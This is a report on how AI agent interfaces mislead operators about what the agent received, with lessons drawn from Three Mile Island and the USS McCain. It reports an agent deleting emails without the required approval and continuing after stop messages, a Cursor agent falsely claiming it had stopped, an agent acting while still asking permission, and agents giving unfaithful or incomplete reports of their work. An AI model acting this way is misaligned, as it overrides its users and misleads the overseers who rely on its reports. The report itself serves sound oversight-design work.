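# How agent interfaces misrepresent what the agent knows to the person supervising it

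## What the agent receives, what the log keeps and what the operator sees

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages, and it can work through many steps without a person prompting each one. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it text, carries out its tool calls and displays the window where a person follows the work. That person, the operator, can interrupt the agent, correct it or approve its proposed actions, and judges it mostly by what the window shows. But the window does not always show accurately what the agent had received when it acted.

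Suppose an operator has asked a coding agent to rework a login module. Halfway through, she types that it must leave the settings file alone. Her message appears in the chat at once, but the harness holds the message until it next calls the model. By then the model has already produced an edit to the settings file. When the edit appears beneath her message a few seconds later, she wrongly concludes that the agent ignored her. According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on its Copilot agent, a correction takes effect only after any tool call the agent has already committed to, and by default it waits until the agent has finished all its current work.

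Something similar may have happened in public in February 2026. Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting emails. A screenshot on the weblog of Willison (2026) shows her messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the deletion commands continue. The screenshot alone does not establish that the agent had read these messages, although news reports such as ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* said it ignored her. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that OpenClaw then aborted a run only if a message was the command "/stop" or exactly one of six words ("stop", "abort",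 "wait" and three others). It treated her longer phrases as ordinary messages, which the agent may not receive immediately. Her posts don't specify the setting that determines whether they were delayed.

### The agent loop

The delay follows from the way agents run. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs, using the example of a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

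1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will receive for its next output. In Codex this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the working directory and finally the operator's request.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the operator or a tool call. Here it is a tool call, a request to print the README. The model runs nothing itself.
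3. The harness runs the command and adds both the request and its result to the context.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer context. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, at which point control goes back to the operator.

A turn runs from the request to the closing message. It can include hundreds of tool calls, Bolin notes, so it may last far longer than an exchange in an ordinary chat.

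Cₖ is the context at the k-th model call. In the simple case, Cₖ₊₁ consists of Cₖ, the model's k-th output, the results of any tool calls in that output, and any operator messages the harness has delivered since the k-th call. Codex sends the complete context with each request and does not rely on a conversation stored at the other end. An operator's message can therefore influence a tool call only if it was in the context of the model call that produced it, and a message typed while the model is writing output k can affect output k+1 at the earliest. GitHub writes that the agent sees a steering message (one meant for the current turn) "in real time", but explains a few lines later that the harness inserts it before the next model call. When model calls are minutes apart, the agent may not see the message until minutes after the operator sends it.

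When the context grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the earlier items with a shorter list that represents them. The input at call k+1 then lacks some of what the model received at call k.

### Three records of one session

In Codex, the model's output arrives as a stream of events. Bolin describes how the harness uses some events to display text on the screen as it comes in, and turns others into items that it appends to the next context. The operator's display and the model's next context therefore draw on the same stream but pass through different code, and nothing guarantees that they stay consistent.

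A session can leave three records. The context record is a stored copy of C₁, C₂ and so on, exactly as the model received them. The event log is the harness's timestamped list of messages, tool calls and results. The agent does not write this log, so *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) could use 355,942 logged tool calls to check what coding agents had written about their own work. The display is what the interface shows before the operator expands anything.

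In normal operation, OpenClaw can log a message and show it to the operator before the agent receives it. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the harness stores an ordinary chat message in a database before acknowledging it, and the operator's other devices can display it while it waits. The turn in progress reads only an earlier part of the transcript, so a message queued for a later turn is not yet in the agent's context. On channels that support a typing indicator, the indicator starts as soon as the message joins the queue, and operators used to messaging people will probably think the agent has read the message and is answering.

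The log can also contain a request that the operator hasn't seen. ConnectOnion's *The snapshot that arrived thirty nine times* (2026) describes a session in which the agent asked for approval and waited for an answer while the operator's browser showed nothing for five minutes. The request was in the stored record, but thirty-nine activity entries, each carrying a copy of the entire session, were clogging the queue to the browser.

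The chat format is part of the problem. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes most language-model products as still using a 2022-style messenger interface, with an input field and a linear history, and proposes a view that shows what the agent "sees" at each moment. When two people chat, someone who replies below a message has usually read it, but the order of items in an agent's chat window may reflect only when the harness displayed them.

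Showing operators the agent's raw context might not give them an accurate view of what it knows. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), six participants had difficulty interpreting the agent's inputs and outputs in a debugging view, and most relied mainly on the agent's stated reasoning. Seven lost track of whether the agent was running, stopped, in error or waiting for them, even though they were watching closely.

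### What the agent knows

In this report, an agent knows a piece of task information if that information was in its context at the model call that produced the action in question. The definition is deliberately narrow so that anyone with a record of the context can check it.

The context record does not show whether the model used the information it had. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, describes a user who asked for a 3D pie chart. The menu offered both 2D and 3D versions, and the agent took the first default. In another trace, the agent followed a familiar procedure for the application even though the screen contradicted it. This suggests a further limit, since models also bring a great deal of background knowledge from training that no context record shows. That knowledge can include how a chart menu usually works, but disputes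 over corrections and approvals concern what an operator typed a minute ago, which training cannot supply.

A third difficulty is that people cannot read everything in a context. Codex's compacted list, for example, includes an encrypted item that carries the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. A context record shows the operator that such an item was present, but not what it contains.

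An agent cannot have ignored a correction that was absent from its context. If the correction was present, the agent may have overlooked it, misread it or set it aside, and finding out which takes more evidence.

Asking an agent what it remembers is a weak substitute for inspecting its context. Yue attributes the deletions to compaction, which she says was triggered by her large inbox and lost her original instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she later asked the agent whether it remembered that it was not to act without her approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer even if the original was no longer in its context. A copy of the context from the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there when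 the agent acted.

Missing information doesn't always make an agent visibly hesitate. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller played with Claude models in one chat of more than six thousand messages. After a compaction, the model had only a brief summary and its own notes. It continued the scene anyway and guessed incorrectly about one missing event.

### Kinds of mismatch

A display can make the agent seem to know more or less than it did. For example, a correction that never reached the agent may appear above an edit, as if the agent had read it before making the change. The operator then blames the agent for disobedience or relies on an instruction that never arrived. If the display instead omits a file the agent read, the agent's next step looks like a guess, and the operator is likely to repeat things the agent already knows and interrupt sound work.

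The causes are more varied, and a single screen may suffer from several of them.

- Order: the display arranges items in a different sequence from the one in which the model received or produced them. A user of the chat program BoltAI reported, in *Chat live stream order is wrong when using Hermes as AI Provider*, that tool calls ended up below all the agent's text, so a comment written after a result would appear to precede it, and the agent would seem to know less.
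- Authorship: text appears under the name of someone who did not write it. OpenClaw has a function that adds a note under the assistant's name without running the agent, and a reader may credit the model with a remark it never produced.
- Omission: the display lacks something the agent received or did. In ConnectOnion's case the missing approval request made a waiting agent look stalled.
- Staleness: the display keeps text that the context has lost, so the agent seems to know more. An agent in *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, a thread on Google's developer forum, told a user that the feedback in question lay in a truncated part of the conversation.
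- Summary: a count or digest stands in for the items themselves and misstates them. carrotRakko, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that the number of tool uses shown for a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) was much higher while it ran than in the line that appeared when it finished. Depending on which figure is wrong, the subagent seems better or worse informed than it was.

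The model can also receive messages labeled with the wrong author. Codex sends the model its working directory in a message with the role "user", although the operator didn't type it.

### Whose error it is

All five are interface faults because the display differs from the context record or the event log. A false statement by the agent is a separate problem, since the display may reproduce it accurately. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread about the code editor Cursor, the agent wrote that it had stopped and was waiting for instructions, then immediately began checking for Python cache files. The window showed both the message and the action correctly, and the event log reveals that the message was false.

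A second Cursor thread, *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, describes a problem that looks much the same to the operator. The reply explains that the Stop button ends the turn, but a command already running may continue until it finishes. The button's label overstates what the button does, so it can mislead the operator even when the agent writes nothing false.

Sometimes the interface shows the relevant item correctly and in the right place, but the operator overlooks it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would resist blaming only the operator. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them, and argue that agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. This seems right as an argument about remedies, since telling people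 to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. Overlooked items are still worth keeping as a separate category, because only evidence about the operator will reveal them; a comparison of the display and logs will find nothing wrong. A detail in a collapsed section, however, counts as an omission by the interface because it was never part of the display.

Some incidents are hard to classify. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor complained that the agent asked whether to proceed and edited the file in the same output, while the user was still reading the question. The model's text implied that it would wait for an answer, but the harness didn't enforce a pause. The explanation that the model produced the question and the edit together came from the agent itself, so it also needs checking against the log.

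Operators need to know whether an agent received a correction because the remedies differ. An agent that never received it needs quicker message delivery or a stop command that works, while one that received it and carried on needs tighter permissions or a better model. The operator's screen can look the same in both cases, and an operator who mistakes an uninformed agent for a disobedient one may rewrite her instructions more forcefully to no effect. After Yue's incident, the developers changed the harness. The first version of their fix accepted "stop openclaw" but still treated "do not do that", another of her messages, as ordinary text. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list both as stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026).

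An operator can also make the opposite error and think a careless agent diligent, if they read only its tidy closing account of files edited and tests run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that such self-reports referred to about one action in eleven. That share did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, so a report's coverage did not indicate whether the work was sound.

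### Calibration

Calibration is the match between an operator's confidence in judgements such as "the agent has read my message" and how often those judgements are right. An operator who is 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred judgements is well calibrated if about ninety are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if sixty are. An operator who learns nothing from the display can still be perfectly calibrated if she says 50 per cent every time and is right half the time.

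The same agent, with the same model and delivery timing, could have either of two displays. The first shows the operator's message in the chat as soon as she presses Enter. The second shows it in grey, marked "waiting", until it enters the context. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 messages are still waiting when she looks. If she treats every message in the chat as received, and is 90 per cent sure each time, she is right only 60 times in 100 with the first display. With the second, she can see which messages are still waiting and be right nearly every time.

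In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U), for the model, the harness, the environment it acts on and the user or institution that delegates the task. The controls the operator sees belong to H, so a developer can redraw them without changing M or anything M receives. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich credit Lee and See with the view that calibrated trust in automation depends on accurate information about a system's performance, process and purpose. By the same reasoning, putting a more capable model behind the first display would leave the operator just as wrong about which messages had arrived.

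A misleading display affects the agent only through what the operator does in response. If she wrongly thinks the agent has received her correction, she has no reason to press Stop, and the agent makes the edit she meant to prevent.

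## What accidents and experiments with earlier automation show about misleading displays

People supervised automatic machinery through panels and screens long before AI agents existed, and misleading displays contributed to some serious accidents. Investigators have reconstructed two of these accidents almost minute by minute, partly from recordings that the people at the controls were not looking at.

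### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A panel light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979).

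The light was working correctly, but it indicated only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island notes that the plant had added the light only after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Staff had needed to know the valve's position in that incident, but the new light did not show it.

A second instrument gave a true reading that misled them further. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and a high water level there normally meant that the whole system had plenty of water. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so one of them, Edward Frederick, shut off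 one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The operators took the rising level as further proof that they had too much water and began draining some off. Much of the reactor core was eventually uncovered and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

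Other instruments indicated that the valve was open. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve meant it was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 230°F, which he attributed to a small leak that usually kept the pipe hot and to the hot water the valve had just released. This explanation was reasonable if the valve had closed, as the light suggested. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

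Around 6 a.m. a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, on a conference call, asked whether anyone had shut the block valve, a backup that could stop the leak. The operators shut it at 6:22. The commission could not establish whether his question prompted them. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and at another that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. In two of these three explanations, the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours trusting the light.

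Besides the light, the commission criticised the operators' training and confusing procedures, and found that the manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded warnings from a similar incident at another plant in 1977. Thomas Pigford, one of the commissioners, added that the plant's instruments had a wide enough range to diagnose the problem, but the control room displayed only part of that range. Investigators benefited from a data recorder that the manufacturer had installed temporarily and never removed. Like an agent's event log, it held much that the people supervising the machine had not seen.

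### Who was steering the John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered the crew to move speed control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the crew accidentally moved steering as well. When the helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering.

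The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, says steering was available throughout. Miller, Rose and colleagues, investigating for the news organisation ProPublica, found that both sailors' screens correctly named the station in control. Neither man noticed the name, which was in a small box, in green text slightly larger than the usual size in a word processor. The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.

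A further misreading made the turn worse. The transfer had unlinked the controls for the ship's two propeller shafts, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept its old speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship harder to the left. The captain could see from an indicator that the rudder was at zero, yet the ship was turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a commentary on the official reports, that displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge of a similar ship.

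The crew's attempts to recover went wrong for similar reasons. A red button at the helm would have brought steering back there, but many sailors thought it sent control to a backup station at the stern. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes how the stern station also had a hidden setting, a rudder order of 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left when sailors there took over. Someone on the bridge then pressed the red button to help them, but this took control away again. The ship hit an oil tanker three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call, and ten sailors died.

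Normally both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering. But the navigation system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and most quickly resolved. The captain had lost confidence in its automated functions and ordered it into a backup mode, in which any station could take control without another's agreement. The earlier alerts probably also made it easier for everyone to believe that the steering had failed.

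Sources disagree about how much the display was to blame. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, according to findings reprinted in the magazine PassageMaker. But it named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. A Navy spokesman told the reporters that there was no single cause and cited complacency among the crew. ProPublica's staff went further than the NTSB in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. After building a replica of the console, they wondered whether any amount of training could have been adequate. Destroyers had sailed with the system for years without a major incident, which suggests that this accident resulted from a poor display combined with tired, barely trained sailors and an unprotected mode. The Navy has since decided to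 fit physical throttles and simpler screens.

At Three Mile Island no light showed the valve's position, but the McCain's screens did show who was steering. Checking the screens against the ship's logs would have shown that the label was correct, but it was easy for people under pressure to miss.

### Mode confusion

The McCain's helmsman made what human-factors researchers call a mode error, an action that would have been right if the machine had been in a different state. The same error can happen in a cockpit where one dial sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who enters the right number in the wrong mode may send the aircraft down far too steeply.

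Sarter and Woods (1993) studied this problem in airline cockpits. They collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system, a computer that can fly much of a route, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. Their later article *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* argues that designers had added modes without helping pilots meet the new demands on their attention, and that the systems' growing autonomy had created new kinds of error. An autopilot can change mode without anyone operating a switch, for example when it reaches a set altitude, so a pilot who remembers every switch she has touched may still be wrong about the current mode.

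*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper prompted partly by four airline accidents, traces mode problems to three difficulties. People misidentify the current mode, do not understand what the machine is doing in it, or cannot predict what it will do next.

Agent interfaces also have modes, and some are barely visible. Pressing Enter may send either a steering message or a queued one, and the two may look the same in the chat. An operator who mistakes a queued message for a steering message will expect her correction to take effect sooner than it will.

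### Three levels of situation awareness

These difficulties match Mica Endsley's account of what it takes to supervise a changing system. In the 1990s Endsley, an engineer, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Experimenters often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and questioning the person in charge.

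The McCain's crew failed at the first level, because nobody noticed the label that named the lee helm. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed the pipe temperature and the falling pressure but didn't understand that together these meant a leak, so they prepared for too much water in the system while the core was becoming uncovered.

Someone supervising an agent can similarly reach one level without reaching the next. She may notice that her message is marked "waiting" without realising that the agent is still working from her old instruction. Or she may realise that but not foresee that its next edit will change the settings file. A delivery label directly helps only with perception, so an inexperienced operator may also need the consequence stated: "The agent will finish its current command before it receives this."

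### Complacency and reliable automation

The accidents show how a misleading display can do harm, but investigators studied them because they ended in disaster. Nobody investigates a panel light that misleads an operator for a minute without consequences. Experiments are better at showing when supervisors tend to miss things.

In a typical experiment on complacency, participants carry out one or two tasks by hand while automation monitors a system, such as a simulated engine, for faults. The automation occasionally misses a fault, and the experimenter counts how many of these the participant catches. People catch fewer when the automation has been consistently reliable than when its reliability has varied. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects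 experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is discouraging for people who supervise agents, because they usually delegate work so that they can do something else.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation. At the low end a machine gathers or analyses information for a person to act on, and at the high end it also chooses and carries out the action. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, they found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and people's ability to recover when the automation failed. These losses were greatest once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, and a coding agent that edits files and runs commands is well past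 that point.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as different in kind from simple systems. Their doubt is reasonable because a laboratory participant knows what counts as an engine fault, while someone supervising a coding agent may be unsure whether an unexpected edit is a mistake. It seems safer to rely on the direction of the pooled results than on their size.

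Automation does not always reduce awareness. According to the review *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving* (2014), drivers of automated cars became less aware of the situation when they were busy with other tasks, but could be more aware than in manual driving when they set out to detect objects around them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, described earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed. The effect of automation seems to depend largely on where people direct the attention it frees.

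The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. A display can't stop an operator from answering email while the agent works, but it can help her find out much more quickly what has changed when she comes back.

### Displays that explain the automation

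An obvious remedy is to show people more of what the automation is doing and why. Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of transparency based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the display shows the agent's goals and current actions. The second level adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. The experiments with this model used planning programs as agents, not language models.

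In 2016, Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model with people directing a group of uncrewed vehicles. The software offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the backup was sometimes better. Participants chose more accurately as the display added reasons and then uncertainty, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

A second experiment that year, by Wright and colleagues, had more mixed results. Participants guided a convoy with the help of a program that suggested route changes. When the program gave reasons for its suggestions, participants were less likely to accept bad ones. But when the display also included ambiguous information, uncritical acceptance rose again. The extra information had made the suggestions harder to judge, and participants seem to have responded by deferring to the program.

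In a 2020 review, Bhaskara and colleagues found some evidence that transparency improves decisions, but considered its effects on workload and trust less settled. A later systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. The experiments vary widely in what they mean by transparency, which probably explains part of the disagreement. One line of reasons beside a proposed route is far less to read than an agent's full trace. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* and found that a side panel showing the agent's decisions helped users feel involved but raised their workload.

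### Does this carry over to language-model agents?

In the transparency experiments, the researchers had built the simulation, so they could make sure that the reasons on the screen were the ones the software was using. A modern agent interface lacks this advantage because a language model writes much of its own account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, and reports that concealed failures. A display could therefore satisfy all three levels of Chen's model with a clearly written plan, reasons and forecast, and still mislead the operator about all three.

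In their 2004 theory of appropriate trust, John Lee and Katrina See argue that people should trust automation as far as its capabilities justify. Poor information can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Both happened on the USS John S. McCain, where the captain distrusted the automated functions after many false alarms and so chose a backup mode whose dangers he did not understand. The theory explains why accurate information matters, but it gives an operator no way to tell whether an agent's account of its own process is accurate.

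Operators of earlier automation did not always have direct sensor readings; the light at Three Mile Island, for example, did not measure the valve's position. An agent's operator has the event log, which the model does not write, as well as the model's own account. The log is the closest thing an agent interface has to instrument readings, and the older research applies to it most directly.

The panel light, unlike an agent's sentences, had a fixed meaning. Once an engineer had explained that it showed the command to the valve and not the valve's position, a well-trained operator could have interpreted it correctly. An agent may write "I have stopped" after stopping, before stopping or, as in the Cursor case, immediately before carrying on. The operator can't learn a stable rule for interpreting the sentence, so the interface has to show her separately whether anything is still running.

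The McCain kept moving while its crew looked for the fault, but an agent's harness can hold back the next model call while the operator checks what has happened. Commands already running may still do damage, so a pause helps only if the display also shows which ones are still running.

### Checks for an agent's interface

The first check is whether the interface shows the actual state or only the last command. If a Stop button changes to "Stopped" as soon as the operator clicks it, it has the same fault as the light at Three Mile Island. The label should read "Stopping" until the harness has confirmed that the model has finished its output and that no command is still running. The grey "waiting" label described earlier passes this check for messages. Similarly, the interface should show a file as saved only after the write has succeeded. A tester can start a command that takes a minute, press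 Stop after ten seconds and see whether the label changes to "Stopped" while the command is still running.

The interface should also show who is in control, meaning who can act next and what they may do without asking. That could be the main agent, a subagent or the operator, perhaps because the agent is waiting for her approval. The McCain's label was accurate and still failed, so the label also needs to be where the operator is already looking, probably beside the box she types in, and it should change conspicuously when control passes. The McCain's normal mode suggests that risky transfers should also require confirmation. If an operator gives an agent permission to edit files without asking her, the change should take effect only when she confirms it. A developer can test the label by switching the mode without warning and asking someone at the screen whether the agent could now delete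 a file without permission.

An old reading can look exactly like a new one. The alarm printer's list at Three Mile Island was more than an hour out of date, and a dashboard that has lost its connection to the harness may keep showing "running" long after the agent has finished or failed. Each status should include the time of its last update, and the label should change if an update is overdue. For files and messages, the time the agent received an item is more useful than the time it appeared on the screen. If an agent read a settings file at 10:02 and the operator changed the file at 10:05, the display should make clear that the agent is still working from the 10:02 version.

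## How to reconstruct what the agent had in its context at each step

To judge whether a display is accurate, a reviewer has to know what was in the agent's context when it acted. The most reliable way to find out is to store every request the harness sends to the model, then trace a few important facts through the stored requests.

### The procedure

1. Store each request exactly as the harness sends it, along with the model's response. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a logging option that covers both for every model call, according to the monitoring company LangWatch. An organisation that routes its requests through its own server can store them there instead.
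2. Stamp each request with a running number, the time, the session, the harness version and the agent that sent it, since subagents send requests of their own. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) list an optional header, added in September, that groups the requests serving one operator prompt.
3. List the facts that matter, such as the operator's constraints, her approvals and the contents of important files. It helps to write each as a question, for example "Which date format must the export keep?" A search for her exact words would miss a summary that kept the rule but reworded it.
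4. For each fact, note when the display first showed it, at which model call it entered the context and at which call it had gone. A fact can leave and come back, so it may need several entries.
5. Compare the display with the context at each call.

For a fact f, let K(f) be the set of calls whose context contained f, and D(f) the set of calls at which the display implied that the agent had it. The display makes the agent seem to know more than it does at calls in D(f) but not in K(f), and less than it does at calls in K(f) but not in D(f).

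Other records are imperfect substitutes for the request. Claude Code can log what each tool returned, but Anthropic's *Hooks reference* warns that this log captures results before any hook (a script that the harness runs at a fixed point) has changed them. The session transcript on the operator's computer is better because, since 14 October 2026, it has recorded each request's tools, parameters and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) so that someone could reproduce the request exactly. But a change released the same day lets a mod (a plugin that alters the harness's behaviour) make the transcript's queue records differ from the prompt as sent. Anthropic's *Changelog* also lists a bug, since fixed, that silently overwrote one session's transcript with another's. It seems sensible to keep the captured requests somewhere the harness cannot write, and to check a few of them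 against the transcript.

Even a captured request may overstate what the model received, because a provider may remove old tool results after the request arrives.

### Compaction

Compaction often causes the largest mismatch between the screen and the agent's context, because it replaces most of the context with a summary in one step but hardly changes the screen. In Claude Code, the operator sees the message "Conversation compacted" and can still scroll up through the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary is meant to keep the operator's requests, key technical concepts, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are removed. A constraint should survive as part of the operator's requests, but a model writes the summary and may leave it out.

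Claude Code automatically re-reads up to five files, choosing the most recently modified, but it restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The display then shows "Referenced file" instead of "Read", which is easy to miss. The project's main instruction file also reloads, but Anthropic notes that rules that apply only to particular folders do not, so an operator who wants a rule to persist should put it in the main file.

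On 14 October 2026, Claude Code's terminal version began compacting conversations of more than 200,000 tokens after about 54 minutes without activity, so compaction can now happen while the operator is away. This is meant to save money and time, because the provider keeps a processed copy of the conversation for only an hour, and after that the next message would require processing everything again. On 30 October, Anthropic extended the feature to its desktop app and to the code editor VS Code. There the harness prepares a summary during the pause but uses it only if the processed copy has expired by the time the operator writes again. Otherwise the agent continues with the full conversation. The model may therefore never have received a summary that exists, and an investigator has to check the next request to find out.

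Claude Code shows a notice after an idle compaction, and the operator can read the summary in a separate transcript view. But few people are likely to compare the summary line by line with a 200,000-token conversation.

Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval had worked well on a small test inbox before her agent deleted her emails, according to the post that Willison reproduces. If compaction caused the deletions, testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, so a test of a display should include at least one session long enough to trigger compaction.

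### Output that arrives incomplete

A line such as "Read auth.ts" shows that the agent opened a file, but not how much of it entered the context. In Claude Code, the model can read a limited number of lines from a chosen starting point. When a shell command produces a very long result, the harness saves it to a file and gives the model the path and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. The model can open the file, but Anthropic notes that the harness doesn't prompt it to. The harness also cuts the middle out of long error messages and marks how many characters are missing. An investigator can see what the model received in the request after the tool call, where the result first enters the context.

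Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code's notifications about background commands have given the model only the start and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters. The change does not shorten the command's output. The model normally wrote the command itself, so the full text is probably still earlier in its context, but after a compaction the shortened version may be all that remains.

What the agent received also depends on the harness version and settings. Until 3 November 2026, an agent that read an unchanged file a second time received only a notice that the file had not changed. Now it receives the contents again. In an older session, two identical "Read" lines may therefore mean that the agent received the contents only once. Claude Code normally inserts a file's contents when an operator mentions the file with the @ sign, but a setting introduced in October makes it send only the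 path. The operator's message can look the same in both cases, so she may wrongly assume that the agent has the contents.

### Reasoning that disappears

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the harness may leave it out of later requests. On 4 November 2026 Anthropic withdrew a fix that had preserved this reasoning when an operator resumed a conversation begun on an older version of Claude Code. The reasoning can now be missing from the model's context even though its earlier answers are still there. If the operator asks why the model rejected an approach yesterday, it may have to construct an explanation from those answers, and she can't tell that explanation from one based on the original reasoning.

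Failed attempts can also disappear from the context. According to Anthropic, when a model produces a malformed tool call, Claude Code drops that output before retrying. An interface that had already displayed the attempt could leave it on the screen, where it would appear to still be in the agent's context.

Codex's compacted context contains an encrypted item. A fact missing from the readable part may survive inside that item, so the investigator should mark the fact "unknown" rather than "absent".

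### Text the operator never sees

Much of the context loads automatically. In the sample session in Anthropic's walkthrough, seven items totalling 7,850 tokens load before the operator types anything, including the system prompt, the agent's notes from previous sessions and two files of instructions. Her first request adds 45 tokens. Judging by these figures, which are illustrative, a chat window may show very little of the context at the start. The walkthrough also labels each item as invisible, mentioned in one line or shown in full, and the same labels would be useful in the list of facts.

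Hooks can insert more text during the session. Claude Code places a hook's message in the context as a "system reminder", which doesn't appear in the chat. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that inserts a message saying a file is generated automatically and the model should edit a different one. The operator wouldn't see why the agent had abandoned the file she named, and she might well wrongly tell it to go back.

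Inserted text can also go out of date. When an operator resumes a session, Claude Code replays most of the saved hook messages without running the hooks again, so a message that gave the time or the latest version of the code now gives an old value. For such facts, the record should include the value the agent received, because the version it was told was current may have been out of date.

### Hooks that alter results

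A hook that runs after a tool call can replace the result before the model receives it, usually to remove passwords or shorten a long list. The command has still run and the telemetry still holds the original output, so anyone who relies on the telemetry will think the agent had information it never received. Anthropic cautions that removing details of an error can lead the model to proceed on a false assumption.

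GitHub's kit for developers who build on its Copilot agent has the same feature. One of its examples replaces a list of results with a count and the first five items. If the display showed the full list, an operator could reasonably wonder why the agent had overlooked the sixth item.

Developers who can't capture whole requests can use another of Claude Code's hooks, which runs after a batch of tool calls finishes and receives the same result text the model will receive. This hook is different from the one that changes only the screen, which can hide a server's name from the operator while the model still works with the real name.

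Hooks could alter what the operator had told the agent. Agents can ask her multiple-choice questions or submit a plan for approval. In cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a hook could replace her answer, or the plan, in the result that the model received. Anthropic stopped this on 9 November 2026, and the model now receives the originals. The release note covers only Cowork's cloud sessions. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before the question can also supply the answer. A company may legitimately use this to ask the question through its own interface, but it means that an answer in the context doesn't prove that the operator gave it.

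### A worked example

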